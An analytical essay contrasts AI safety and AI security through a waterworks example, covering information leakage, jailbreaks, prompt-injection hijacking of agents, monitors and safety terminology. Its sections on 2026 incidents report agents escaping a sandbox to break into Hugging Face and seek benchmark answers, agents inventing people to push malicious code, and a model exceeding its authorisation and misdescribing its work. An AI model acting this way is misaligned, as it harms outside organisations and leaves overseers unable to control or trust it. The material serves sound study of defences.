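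Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A small adversary model questioned a larger one whose inputs and outputs passed through a safety filter. In biology, one of the two adversary models obtained an average leakage of 0.95 with harmless-looking questions and 0.43 with a standard jailbreak. In chemistry, its averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The second adversary also extracted more with harmless-looking questions than with the jailbreak, in both subjects. A filter that judges one reply at a time can therefore miss much of the information leaked over a conversation.

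This reply lets a security analysis cover public information. It compares the adversary's position with and without the model, as a measure of uplift should. It also allows a developer to set a limit on leakage and design a system to stay within it.

The limit also makes the system less useful, though. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that stays within the limit by randomly returning some empty replies. If a question could leak as much as 1 unit and the limit is 0.1, the system may answer only one time in ten, so honest users who ask the same kind of question get a tenth of the value. Leakage can also add up over a conversation. To keep ten such questions within 0.1 in total, the system might have to answer each of them only one time in a hundred. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits leakage in this way must reduce usefulness, because the same knowledge serves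 honest and malicious users.

Even then, the measure misses some of the uplift, because it tracks what the adversary believes, whereas harm depends on what the adversary can do. In the laboratory trial, eight weeks of unrestricted questions to the models did not make people more likely to finish the core tasks, yet a leakage score could have been high. For RSA-896, a leakage score might well be low even though the work got done, because the factoring method was already public and Claude contributed programming work.

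Someone also has to decide which answers are dangerous. A developer could list "a working attack on a signature scheme" as dangerous, but recognising one may take an expert, and a filter would have to do it before the reply went out. In addition to its work on HAWK, Claude improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and Anthropic writes that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

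Secrecy also works less well for discoveries than for documents. Nobody can change a mathematical fact the way a waterworks can change a leaked door code, and anyone with a similar model may find the fact independently. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Keeping the findings secret mainly gains time, which the two companies are using to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

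Developers don't keep every such discovery secret. In November Anthropic shared a different set of results, about the lattice problems behind some of the newer standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack required far too many computing resources to threaten those standards at present. It welcomed the disclosure and urged AI companies to also report which systems had resisted attack. Anthropic published these findings but withheld the others, most likely because only the withheld ones could soon hurt somebody. If so, the company decided what to keep confidential by estimating harm.

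### Is a broken guardrail a breach?

The other reply from the security side does not require a list of dangerous facts. When a researcher tricks a model into explaining how to build a bomb, critics often answer that the explanation is too naive to work, so nobody is in danger. Qi and colleagues respond that the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so security has failed if an attacker can break it, whether or not the answer is useful.

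This is strictly a point about integrity, since the guardrail no longer does what its developer intended, so it supports security as a discipline more than a framing limited to disclosure. The argument is still strong, because a tester can check whether a model refuses without testing whether its bomb instructions work. Qi and colleagues also expect jailbroken models to become more dangerous as they become more powerful, and a developer that learned to protect its guardrails while the answers were useless will be better prepared.

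If the provider had trained the chatbot to refuse questions about poisoning water and the man had used a jailbreak to get his answers, the security team could have recorded a breach, closed his account and repaired the weakness. The uplift would still have been the reason the incident mattered, but the broken guardrail would have been much easier to detect than the uplift.

A count of broken guardrails alone is a poor measure of harm, because a useless bomb recipe and a useful one each count as one failure. People can also gain a lot of capability without breaking any guardrails. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. The poisoner might need to ask only the questions a chemistry student would ask, and the chatbot would be right to answer the student.

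The attack on HAWK involved no jailbreak either, since Anthropic wanted the model to look for weaknesses. No guardrail blocked that work or the AES project. Claude did refuse at first in the AES project, but only because it judged the problem impossible, and a few encouraging messages were enough to change that.

Anthropic and OpenAI write that they are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Once those safeguards are in place, a user who bypasses them to obtain such an attack commits a breach in Qi and colleagues' sense. The safeguards could also block independent cryptographers who test a scheme before the public has to rely on it. To decide whom the model should refuse, a developer has to estimate who would use the help and what they would do with it, and testing whether the safeguards hold does not provide that estimate.

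## Harmful actions: when an AI agent does damage with access it was given

An AI agent can do damage directly, often through an account or tool its owner deliberately gave it, whereas the man with the chatbot still had to poison the water himself. At the waterworks, an agent could do damage in four ways, which differ in who, if anyone, wanted the bad result. Suppose the plant now also lets its assistant install software updates on the pump controllers, and the manual allows any chlorine dose from 1 to 4 mg per litre.

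| Case | At the waterworks | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks the agent | Hidden instructions in a supplier's email make the assistant set the dose to 20 mg per litre | Kept | Lost | Kept | Overdosed water reaches the town |
| The agent obeys a malicious user | An operator with a grudge tells the assistant to set the dose to zero overnight | Kept | Disputed | Kept | Germs reach the taps |
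| The agent exceeds its task unprompted | Asked why a pump is noisy, the assistant installs an update on the pump's controller, which freezes for three hours | Kept | Lost | Lost | Germs reach the taps |
| The agent does exactly what it was told | Told to save money, the assistant holds the dose at 1 mg per litre, and a storm washes mud and germs into the river | Kept | Kept | Kept | Germs reach the taps |

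All four endanger the town without disclosing anything. In real hijackings, attackers often seek data, as when emails made Gemini send out passport numbers, but they can use the same method to misuse any tool the agent has.

It is disputed whether the operator breached integrity, because his account lets him set any dose. His change was improper if that means a change the plant's owners would never want, but not if it means one his permissions forbid.

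Attackers have interfered with real waterworks in similar ways without using AI. *Internet-exposed HMIs are a risk to water facilities, CISA warns* (Alger, 2024) describes intruders who tampered with settings, disabled alarms and changed administrators' passcodes.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with approved software, used it to reach the internet, and searched for the benchmark's answers at Hugging Face. Some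 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used login details exposed on the internet to access four accounts on other online services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face published further findings about customer content on July 27, so its first notice did not fully cover the data involved.

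The loss of data was a large part of the damage to Hugging Face in this breach, but the company also had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. For a weekend it had lost control of part of its own systems, which would have mattered even if the agents had copied nothing. At OpenAI, the agents' heavy use had already knocked out the internal software service on July 4, a failure of availability. OpenAI's customers lost no data, so a review limited to their data would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, even though its agents caused the harm at both companies.

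Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, some of which were probably impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 (22%) of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on a message board that the agents had improvised to help one another.

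Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar experience later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

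The main damage was the attempted harm to the maintainer and to anyone who later ran the code, rather than data loss. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. An ordinary security alarm about data leaving AISI's network exposed the behaviour, which supports watching for leaks, but the alarm came on July 28 and the behaviour had begun on July 25.

AISI reports unsanctioned actions in about one in five Mythos 5 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often such agents misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that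 it was dealing with real people.

The third event affected nobody outside OpenAI. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to the user. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. No data had leaked, so a company that judged its models only by leaks would have had no reason to hold this one back.

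The decision is more striking because the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had done well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and gave up on its successor less than four weeks later. A new version of a model can evidently be worse than the last at staying within its task, even when its developer is testing for that.

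### Does least privilege already cover this?

A security engineer could reply that these cases fall outside security only if it is defined narrowly, since the CIA triad includes integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Security engineers also follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs. On this view, the waterworks made a basic mistake when it let one assistant read outside email, set the dose and update the controllers.

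The reply works very well against hijacking. An assistant that reads suppliers' emails does not need to control the pumps, so the plant can use two separate assistants. Instructions hidden in an email then reach only the assistant that cannot change anything. Microsoft's FIDES enforces a similar separation within a single agent.

Limiting access works nearly as well against the assistant that is asked to diagnose a noisy pump and installs an update nobody requested, since the diagnosis mostly requires permission to read logs. AISI drew the same lesson from its own tests. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but this let them do far more. It now intends to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. OpenAI likewise concluded that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever".

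OpenAI's sandbox was already meant to enforce least privilege, though. The agents were supposed to have access to software packages and little else, but they escaped through the package service. OpenAI now wants several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. It is also hard to predict what access an open-ended task will require. An assistant diagnosing a problem with the dosing may need permission to run a pump, which it could then run at the wrong moment.

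Security teams call the operator with a grudge an insider threat. The plant could let him set any dose from 1 to 4 mg per litre and require a colleague's approval for anything else. This ordinary access rule would stop him from setting the dose to zero. But to choose those limits sensibly, someone has to find out what too little and too much chlorine do to people. The security team can then enforce the rule without knowing this.

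Least privilege does not help with the order to save money, because the assistant needs permission to lower the dose within the manual's range to do its job, and it does the damage with that permission. The manager meant well, the assistant obeyed, and all the equipment worked. One could stretch the definition of integrity to cover any system that produces a bad result, which would make this a security failure too, but the security team would still need someone who knows how a storm affects river water.

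So far, the evidence from 2026 favours the security side. The agents at Hugging Face and in AISI's tests plainly went beyond what anyone had authorised, and tighter security would probably have stopped much of it. The nearest real example of an agent doing as it was told with bad results comes from Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* retells the company's account of an exercise in which Claude had to find a path to a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, and was given no limits on what it could access. It did have an internet connection, and it treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise.

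The Institute for Security and Technology considers this a clear case of an agent acquiring resources without authorisation, and adds that the model carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. The instructions were also at fault, so preventing a repeat would mean correcting the prompt as well as the network. A list of attackers and their routes would not have revealed the problem with the prompt.

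### Authorised and acceptable

The order to save money exposes a gap that better permissions can narrow but not close. A security engineer asks whether an action was authorised, and a safety engineer asks whether its effect is acceptable. Let *P(u)* be the set of actions that a user or program *u* may take, let *s* be the state of the plant and its surroundings, and let *E(a, s)* be the effect of action *a* in that state. Then

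*a* is authorised if *a* belongs to *P(u)*, and

*a* is acceptable if *E(a, s)* stays within limits that people can tolerate.

The first condition depends on who is acting, and the second on the state of the world. The command "Set the dose to 1 mg per litre", sent from the same account, makes people ill after a storm but not in a dry week. Either condition can therefore hold without the other.

| | Acceptable effect | Harmful effect |
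|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The operator sets the usual 2 mg per litre | The assistant holds the dose at 1 mg per litre during a storm |
| **Unauthorised** | A trainee borrows a colleague's login and corrects a dose of 20 to 2 | A hijacked assistant sets the dose to 20 |

A security engineer can make a permission depend on conditions in the world, for example by allowing 1 mg per litre only while the river is clear. With enough such rules, the authorised actions would be almost the same as the acceptable ones. But each rule covers only a condition that someone has thought of and that a sensor can report. To write the rules, the engineer would have to work out what in the plant could hurt people and when, which is a safety engineer's work.

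In 2021, someone or something changed the sodium hydroxide setting at a waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, to a toxic level. Waterworks use small amounts of the chemical to make water less acidic. The authorities first suspected an intruder, but the International Society of Automation (ISA) writes that later investigations pointed to a possible accident and that nobody may ever be able to confirm it. The police need to know the cause, but whether the change was authorised may matter little to the people who drink the water, because they need a device that keeps toxic water out of the pipes in either case.

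Authorisation also matters because an unauthorised action can be a warning even when it does no harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in the internal software service, using a login the company had given them for downloading packages. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation the company was running, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

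A company that counted only actual harm would have ignored those signals and everything AISI found. The staff on June 27 knew where the activity came from and that the company had approved the test, but that did not settle whether the agents' behaviour was acceptable.

### Controls on the effect

Some controls work without knowing who gave a command or why. The simplest limits the effect a command can have. Suppose the waterworks buys a dosing pump so small that, at normal flow, it cannot add more than 4 mg per litre. A hijacker who orders 20 mg per litre will then get only 4. This limit holds only under the conditions it assumes. If the flow falls to a third of normal, the same pump can add 12 mg per litre. The limit also does not prevent a dose that is too low.

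Reversibility is another protection. If treated water spends six hours in a storage tank before it reaches the town, staff have six hours to notice and correct a wrong dose. Software can have similar delays. The agent in AISI's tests could only propose a change to the open-source project, and a person had to approve it before it took effect. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody can make a copied private file secret again, which is a good reason to guard such files closely.

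The most dependable control at the waterworks would probably be an independent interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous state whatever the main controls are doing. A separate analyser could measure the chlorine in the water leaving the plant and close the outlet if the level was too high or too low. It would catch all four failures in the first table, including the storm, because it responds to the measured chlorine level regardless of the command given. Closing the outlet might leave the town without water for some hours, and an attacker may also target the interlock itself.

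Security agencies already recommend such devices, which strengthens the case that a broad reading of security is enough. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021), written with the FBI and two other agencies, warns that intruders threaten the supply of clean water. Route Fifty's *Joint cyber advisory issued for water treatment facilities* (2021) reports that the advice includes independent safety systems, such as geared valves and pressure switches, that physically prevent dangerous conditions if an attacker takes over the controls. WaterISAC's *12 Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2024), a guide from the sector's security organisation, lists these systems as its eighth fundamental. Although the agencies recommend them as a defence against attackers, a pressure switch works equally well when a confused AI assistant is operating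 the controls.

For agents that work only with software, developers can cap how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes in an hour. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Giving the agents the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products could also cut their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI believes that its product safeguards would have prevented the incident.

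That may be right, but the agents in those records had no reviewer to evade, and agents that knew of one might have behaved differently. A reviewer that is also a language model is less independent than a pressure switch, because the same misleading text could fool both the reviewer and the agent.

Reviewing actions afterwards is weaker still. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI is now building monitors that can block an agent's actions during a test. Monitoring also costs money because it needs extra computing, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20% during development.

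Limits are much harder to set when the harm depends on what a message means, because no instrument can measure deceit the way an analyser measures chlorine, to a fraction of a milligram. A cap of ten messages a day would still have let AISI's agent write to the maintainer under a false name.

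## What "safety" and "security" mean, and where the definitions collide

A pressure switch that stops a hijacked AI assistant also stops a confused one, so a waterworks could list it as either security or safety equipment. The label often determines which team examines a danger and with what methods, and a danger that neither team considers its responsibility may go unexamined. Writers on AI and on critical infrastructure distinguish safety from security in at least three ways: by intent, by the direction of the damage, and by what needs protecting.

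### Accident or malice

*AI Safety vs. AI Security: Demystifying the Distinction and Boundaries* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, a stuck chlorine sensor is a safety problem, while an intruder faking the sensor's readings is a security problem, even if both cause the same overdose.

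Their best argument is an old example from computer networks. Someone sending a message over a noisy line can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The recipient repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that noise has altered the text. But an opponent who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Because a measure can work well against accidents and fail completely against an attacker, engineers have a practical reason to distinguish safety from security.

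Sorting events by intent works only when someone knows the intent. Nobody may ever confirm whether an intruder or an accident changed the chemical setting at Oldsmar, so that event may remain unclassified. Qi and colleagues add that some people feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016.

Sorting by intent also divides work that security teams treat as one job. If an employee uploads a model's weights to a public server by mistake, this isn't a security failure on a strict reading of Lin, Sun and Shroff's definitions, because there was no attack. Most security teams would call it one, and NIST counts human error among its sources of threats.

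### Which way the damage travels

Qi and colleagues, like Khlaaf, distinguish safety from security mainly by the direction of harm, with safety covering harm from the system and security covering harm to it. But they say the danger to the system comes from "malicious external actors", so a lightning strike that destroys the plant's servers fits neither definition. Khlaaf avoids this gap by describing the outside influences as "often-adversarial", which allows for non-adversarial ones such as weather.

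The advantage of this approach is that an engineer can start work without knowing who or what will cause the trouble. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2015) makes the related point that when a system does something its owners do not want, its properties determine the consequences in the same way whether the cause was chance or a deliberate act.

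Whether a harm is a safety or a security matter then depends on where the system ends. The IEC's definition of an industrial control system includes its personnel, so the operator with a grudge is part of the system, and the harm he does to the town is a safety matter. If the system is only the equipment, he is part of its surroundings, and his tampering is a security matter. The same problem arises with AI systems. In July, OpenAI's agents knocked out the company's own software service. If the system was the agents, they damaged their surroundings. If it was OpenAI's whole research network, the system damaged itself, which a definition limited to harm between a system and its surroundings doesn't cover.

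### Information or people

French engineers sometimes separate two senses of *sécurité* by adding a second noun. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) gives *sécurité innocuité* (harmlessness) as a translation of "safety" and *sécurité confidentialité* as a translation of "security". The second term names security after confidentiality, although the paper describes confidentiality as an essential concern of security but not the only one.

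Sorting safety from security by what needs protecting is easy for a file or a person's lungs, but it sometimes contradicts ordinary usage. Airport staff who search bags for bombs are protecting people, so they would count as safety staff, even though they are usually called security staff. This method can also put one case in both categories, because information is often about someone. If a clinic's list of HIV patients leaks, the clinic has failed to protect information, and the people on the list may lose jobs or friends.

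### The SEMA grid

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) combine intent and direction in *The SEMA referential framework*. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. They wanted to prevent misunderstandings early in the design of critical infrastructure, when people from several engineering disciplines may use "safety" and "security" differently without noticing.

*The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020) explains that such combined schemes can also include a system's ability not to harm itself. Three directions and two kinds of cause give six combinations, illustrated below with the waterworks example.

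| Direction of damage | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings to system | Lightning destroys the plant's servers | An intruder locks the operators out of the controls |
| System to surroundings | The assistant misreads a unit and overdoses the water | An operator with a grudge cuts the dose to zero |
| System to itself | The assistant runs a pump against a closed valve and burns out the motor | A technician uses the plant's own software to wreck a pump |

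To use the grid, an engineer marks the cells that their definition of "safety" covers, does the same for "security", and compares the result with a colleague's. If the engineer sorts events by intent and the colleague sorts them by direction, the engineer marks columns and the colleague marks rows. They agree that the misread unit is a safety problem and the lockout is a security problem, but disagree about the lightning and the operator with a grudge. Apart from damage the plant does to itself, these are the only kinds of event in dispute, though the two could argue for a long time before noticing this.

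Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet placed the definitions used in electricity networks, nuclear generation, and telecommunications on the grid and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The grid does not settle which definition is right. It also does not record what needs protecting, so a stolen diagram and a jammed pump can end up in the same box.

### Four hard cases

In one hypothetical case, a customer gets help with a poison from a chatbot by asking only ordinary questions. In a second, an attacker uses an email to hijack a waterworks' AI assistant, which then raises the chlorine dose. In a third, a hospital's model for reading skin photographs misses more cancers in dark-skinned patients because most of its training pictures showed light skin. In a fourth, a foreign state steals a developer's model weights.

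| Case | By intent | By direction | By what needs protecting | Place in SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a poison | Unclear | Safety | Safety | Malicious, system to surroundings |
| Hijacked assistant | Security | Both | Safety | Malicious, surroundings to system and then system to surroundings |
| Biased medical model | Safety | Safety | Safety | Accidental, system to surroundings |
| Stolen weights | Security | Security | Security | Malicious, surroundings to system |

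The poisoner is the hardest case to classify by intent, because it is unclear whose intent counts. If the developer's intent counts, the harm is unintended and therefore a safety problem, but the same reasoning would make the hijacking a safety problem too. If the poisoner's intent counts, the harm is deliberate and falls outside safety. Yet he has not attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, so it may fall outside security as well. Lin, Sun and Shroff accept that misuse often lies where the two fields meet. Their examples are a model that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user (safety) and an attacker who uses prompt injection to obtain malicious code (security). The poisoner fits neither example, because he gets correct advice and does not trick the model.

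There is a fairly good case for treating misuse by an authorised customer as a security problem. IEC reproduces a note on "inside attacks", in which someone authorised to use a system uses it in a way that those who authorised them have not approved. A customer who uses an AI system to work on poisons, against the provider's terms, seems to fit that description. But IEC counts only deliberate evasion of security as an attack, and that is hard to prove against someone whose questions could come from a chemistry student. According to Lin, Sun and Shroff, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead includes malicious use under safety.

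Sorting by direction makes the hijacked assistant both a security problem and a safety problem, because the attack comes in through an email and the harm goes out through a pump. This is useful because the plant has to keep hidden instructions away from the assistant and excess chlorine out of the pipes. Sorting by what needs protecting makes it only a safety problem, which could leave all of it with engineers who have never heard of prompt injection.

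Everyone puts the medical model under safety, and Lin, Sun and Shroff themselves mention medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of bias. But this agreement depends on the bias being accidental. If someone had planted doctored photographs in the training data, sorting by intent would make the same missed cancers a security problem, even though a doctor who noticed them could not tell whether the cause was accidental or deliberate.

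People can agree on what to call the theft of a model's weights and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Copying the weights leaves the developer's model running exactly as before, so the theft damages the system only if lost confidentiality counts as damage. A developer who sees only lost intellectual property might reasonably spend far less on guarding the weights than one who expects the thief to use them against other people.

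A dispute is merely verbal if the two sides would still examine the same things after they swapped labels. The argument over the hijacked assistant is merely verbal, provided that someone does both jobs. The argument over the poisoner is substantive, because a company that adopts both of Lin, Sun and Shroff's definitions word for word could find that neither its safety team nor its security team is responsible for him.

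### Sixty terms with more than one meaning

The standards for plants also define many other words in different ways. IEC's technical report on safety and security includes a list of terms with multiple definitions. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, writes that six of the 12 terms on the list have only one definition. By his count, about 60 terms have more than one definition across IEC 61508, the safety standard, and IEC 62443, the security standard, and for about half of those terms the definitions differ moderately to significantly.

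Ladkin is a severe critic of the technical report and complains that committee members ignored his comments on earlier drafts. His figure of 30 is also rough, because what counts as a moderate difference is a matter of judgement. The scale of the problem is still plausible, since by Ladkin's reckoning the report has 27 pages of real content and definitions take up about half of them.

Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve, and an engineer who knows about them loses only a little time. In information security, a "control" is any protective measure, such as a password rule, but in an industrial plant it usually means running the process. IEC therefore uses "countermeasure" for the first meaning.

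The security standard defines a "countermeasure" as something that reduces a threat, a vulnerability or an attack, for example by "minimizing the harm it can cause". When IEC copied this definition into its report, it added a note that "minimizing the harm" does not relate to functional safety. But the report takes its general definition of "harm" from the functional safety standard, so "harm" apparently has a different meaning inside the definition of "countermeasure".

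The note is probably meant to stop people from counting safety equipment as security equipment, or the reverse. At the waterworks, for example, the analyser that closes the outlet when the chlorine is too high would limit the harm from a hijacked assistant. If the security team lists it as a countermeasure and the safety team lists it as a safety function, the plant may appear to have two protections when it has one. If each team leaves it to the other, perhaps nobody will check whether an intruder could switch it off.

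The two fields use "incident" for different events. IEC's definition, taken from its security standards, covers an unexpected event that interrupts a service or reduces its quality, or that might do so. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, treats an AI incident as a harmful event. In one of its examples, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old girl. The service was working, so a plant engineer would have to interpret "quality" broadly to call this an incident. The engineer would record an incident if the assistant at the waterworks went offline for an hour while operators set the dose by hand, but the AI researcher would not, because the outage caused no harm.

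The OECD post adds that every security incident is a harm event, which is not true under IEC's definition. A break-in that staff stop in time still counts as a security incident under that definition because it could have interrupted the service, even though it hurt nobody. Anyone merging a plant's incident log with a database of AI incidents would have to either drop the near misses or report them as harm.

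People in the two fields also need different facts about the same event. A safety investigator wants to know who was hurt and how badly. A security team needs to know how an attacker could repeat it, how many people know the method, and whether other products share the weak component. The answers affect what the team publishes. The team has little reason to hide a weakness that attackers already know, but if few people know about it, the team may keep quiet until it has a repair. Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out that safety researchers, by contrast, aim for as much openness as possible.

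The post proposes either adding optional security fields to the OECD's reporting format or marking security incidents and handling them separately. It also proposes a clear way to pass a case from one process to the other, because the first report of an accident may not show whether somebody could cause it on purpose. This seems sensible, because a single form with every field compulsory would require people reporting an accident, such as the family of the ten-year-old, to give details of an attack that never happened.

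### Red teaming and other borrowed words

Khlaaf objects to how AI developers use "red teaming", a term they took from cybersecurity. There, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and later updating the model. Khlaaf considers this a test of the harm a model might do and suggests calling it boundary testing or stress testing.

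Khlaaf's complaint dates from 2023, and the AI meaning of "red-teaming" is now probably too common to change. It is also less loose than Khlaaf suggests, since a tester who tries to defeat a guardrail is acting as an opponent. But the older meaning also covered the people who are supposed to notice an attack, and the newer one leaves them out. Testing with thousands of harmful prompts would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff would let the agents continue after the security alert in June, while a staged attack might have. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has red-teamed a model without ever having tested its own response to an attack, and a customer who knows the term from cybersecurity will assume that it has tested that response.

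Khlaaf similarly objects to using "safety" to mean alignment with human values, because a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. A team that tests only whether a model follows its developer's wishes may never check whether those wishes could cause harm. It would pass the waterworks assistant that lowered the dose to save money.

### Languages with one word for both

English has separate words for safety and security, but many languages have only one, as Bieder and Pettersen Gould note. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both ideas. French has two words but no settled way of using them. The French summary of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book uses *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security, while the nuclear industry does the opposite.

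Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security can affect what engineers check, even though translators can usually add an adjective to distinguish them. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a carmaker claims that its self-driving car has a protection for every dangerous situation that its engineers have identified. An attacker then gets round the check on software updates and installs one that changes how readily the car recognises objects. This security threat defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call both an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete, and might not ask for a threat model or for evidence that the update check works.

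Zhao proposes translating "security" as *anbao*, a word Chinese diplomats use for protecting people and premises. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would explain the new term when they first used it. Zhao concedes that the existing names are very well established and that Chinese researchers already know the difference between the two ideas, but argues that they have to explain it each time because titles, checklists and database fields have no room for an explanation.

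Separate words for safety and security would probably help, but English shows that they aren't enough. The British institute that replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 had both words available, and so did the IEC, which has 60 conflicting terms. Having two words can even make it easier for an organisation to leave something out, since it can adopt one and exclude the other.

Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funding programme explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. Another US agency, DARPA, was funding defences against attacks on AI, so it might have supported that research. But a team that wanted to study both a stuck chlorine sensor and a forged reading from the same sensor would have had to leave the forgery out of its application to the Foundation.

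## Risk as a failure rate and risk as an opponent's choice

A safety engineer and a security engineer would measure the danger from the waterworks' chlorine sensor differently. The safety engineer would look up how often such sensors stick. The security engineer would ask who might want to forge a reading and whether they could, and past failures are little help in answering that.

### How reliable must safety equipment be?

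Safety engineers start from severity and likelihood and then decide how much risk is tolerable, since no plant can reduce it to zero. If the risk is higher than that, they add a safety function, such as the separate analyser that closes the waterworks' outlet, and work out how reliable it has to be. For equipment that acts only in an emergency,

*frequency of harm = frequency of emergencies × probability of failure on demand*

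The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the equipment fails to act in an emergency. Suppose the dosing controls go badly wrong once in ten years, and the owners will tolerate an overdose reaching the town once in 5,000 years. The analyser must then fail in no more than one emergency in 500, a probability of 0.002.

IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

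| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | At most 1 in 10 emergencies |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | At most 1 in 10,000 |

A leaflet from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs applies this scale to equipment that faces no more than one emergency a year. The analyser falls under SIL 2, but the owners should specify the 0.002 as well, because a device at the weak end of SIL 2 fails once in 100 emergencies, which would mean an overdose every 1,000 years.

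An engineer can also choose a level without calculating any frequencies. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes a risk graph, a chart on which the engineer describes in words the severity, the exposure, the likelihood of the danger and the chance of avoiding it, then reads off the required level. For the highest risks on the chart, a single electronic system is not enough.

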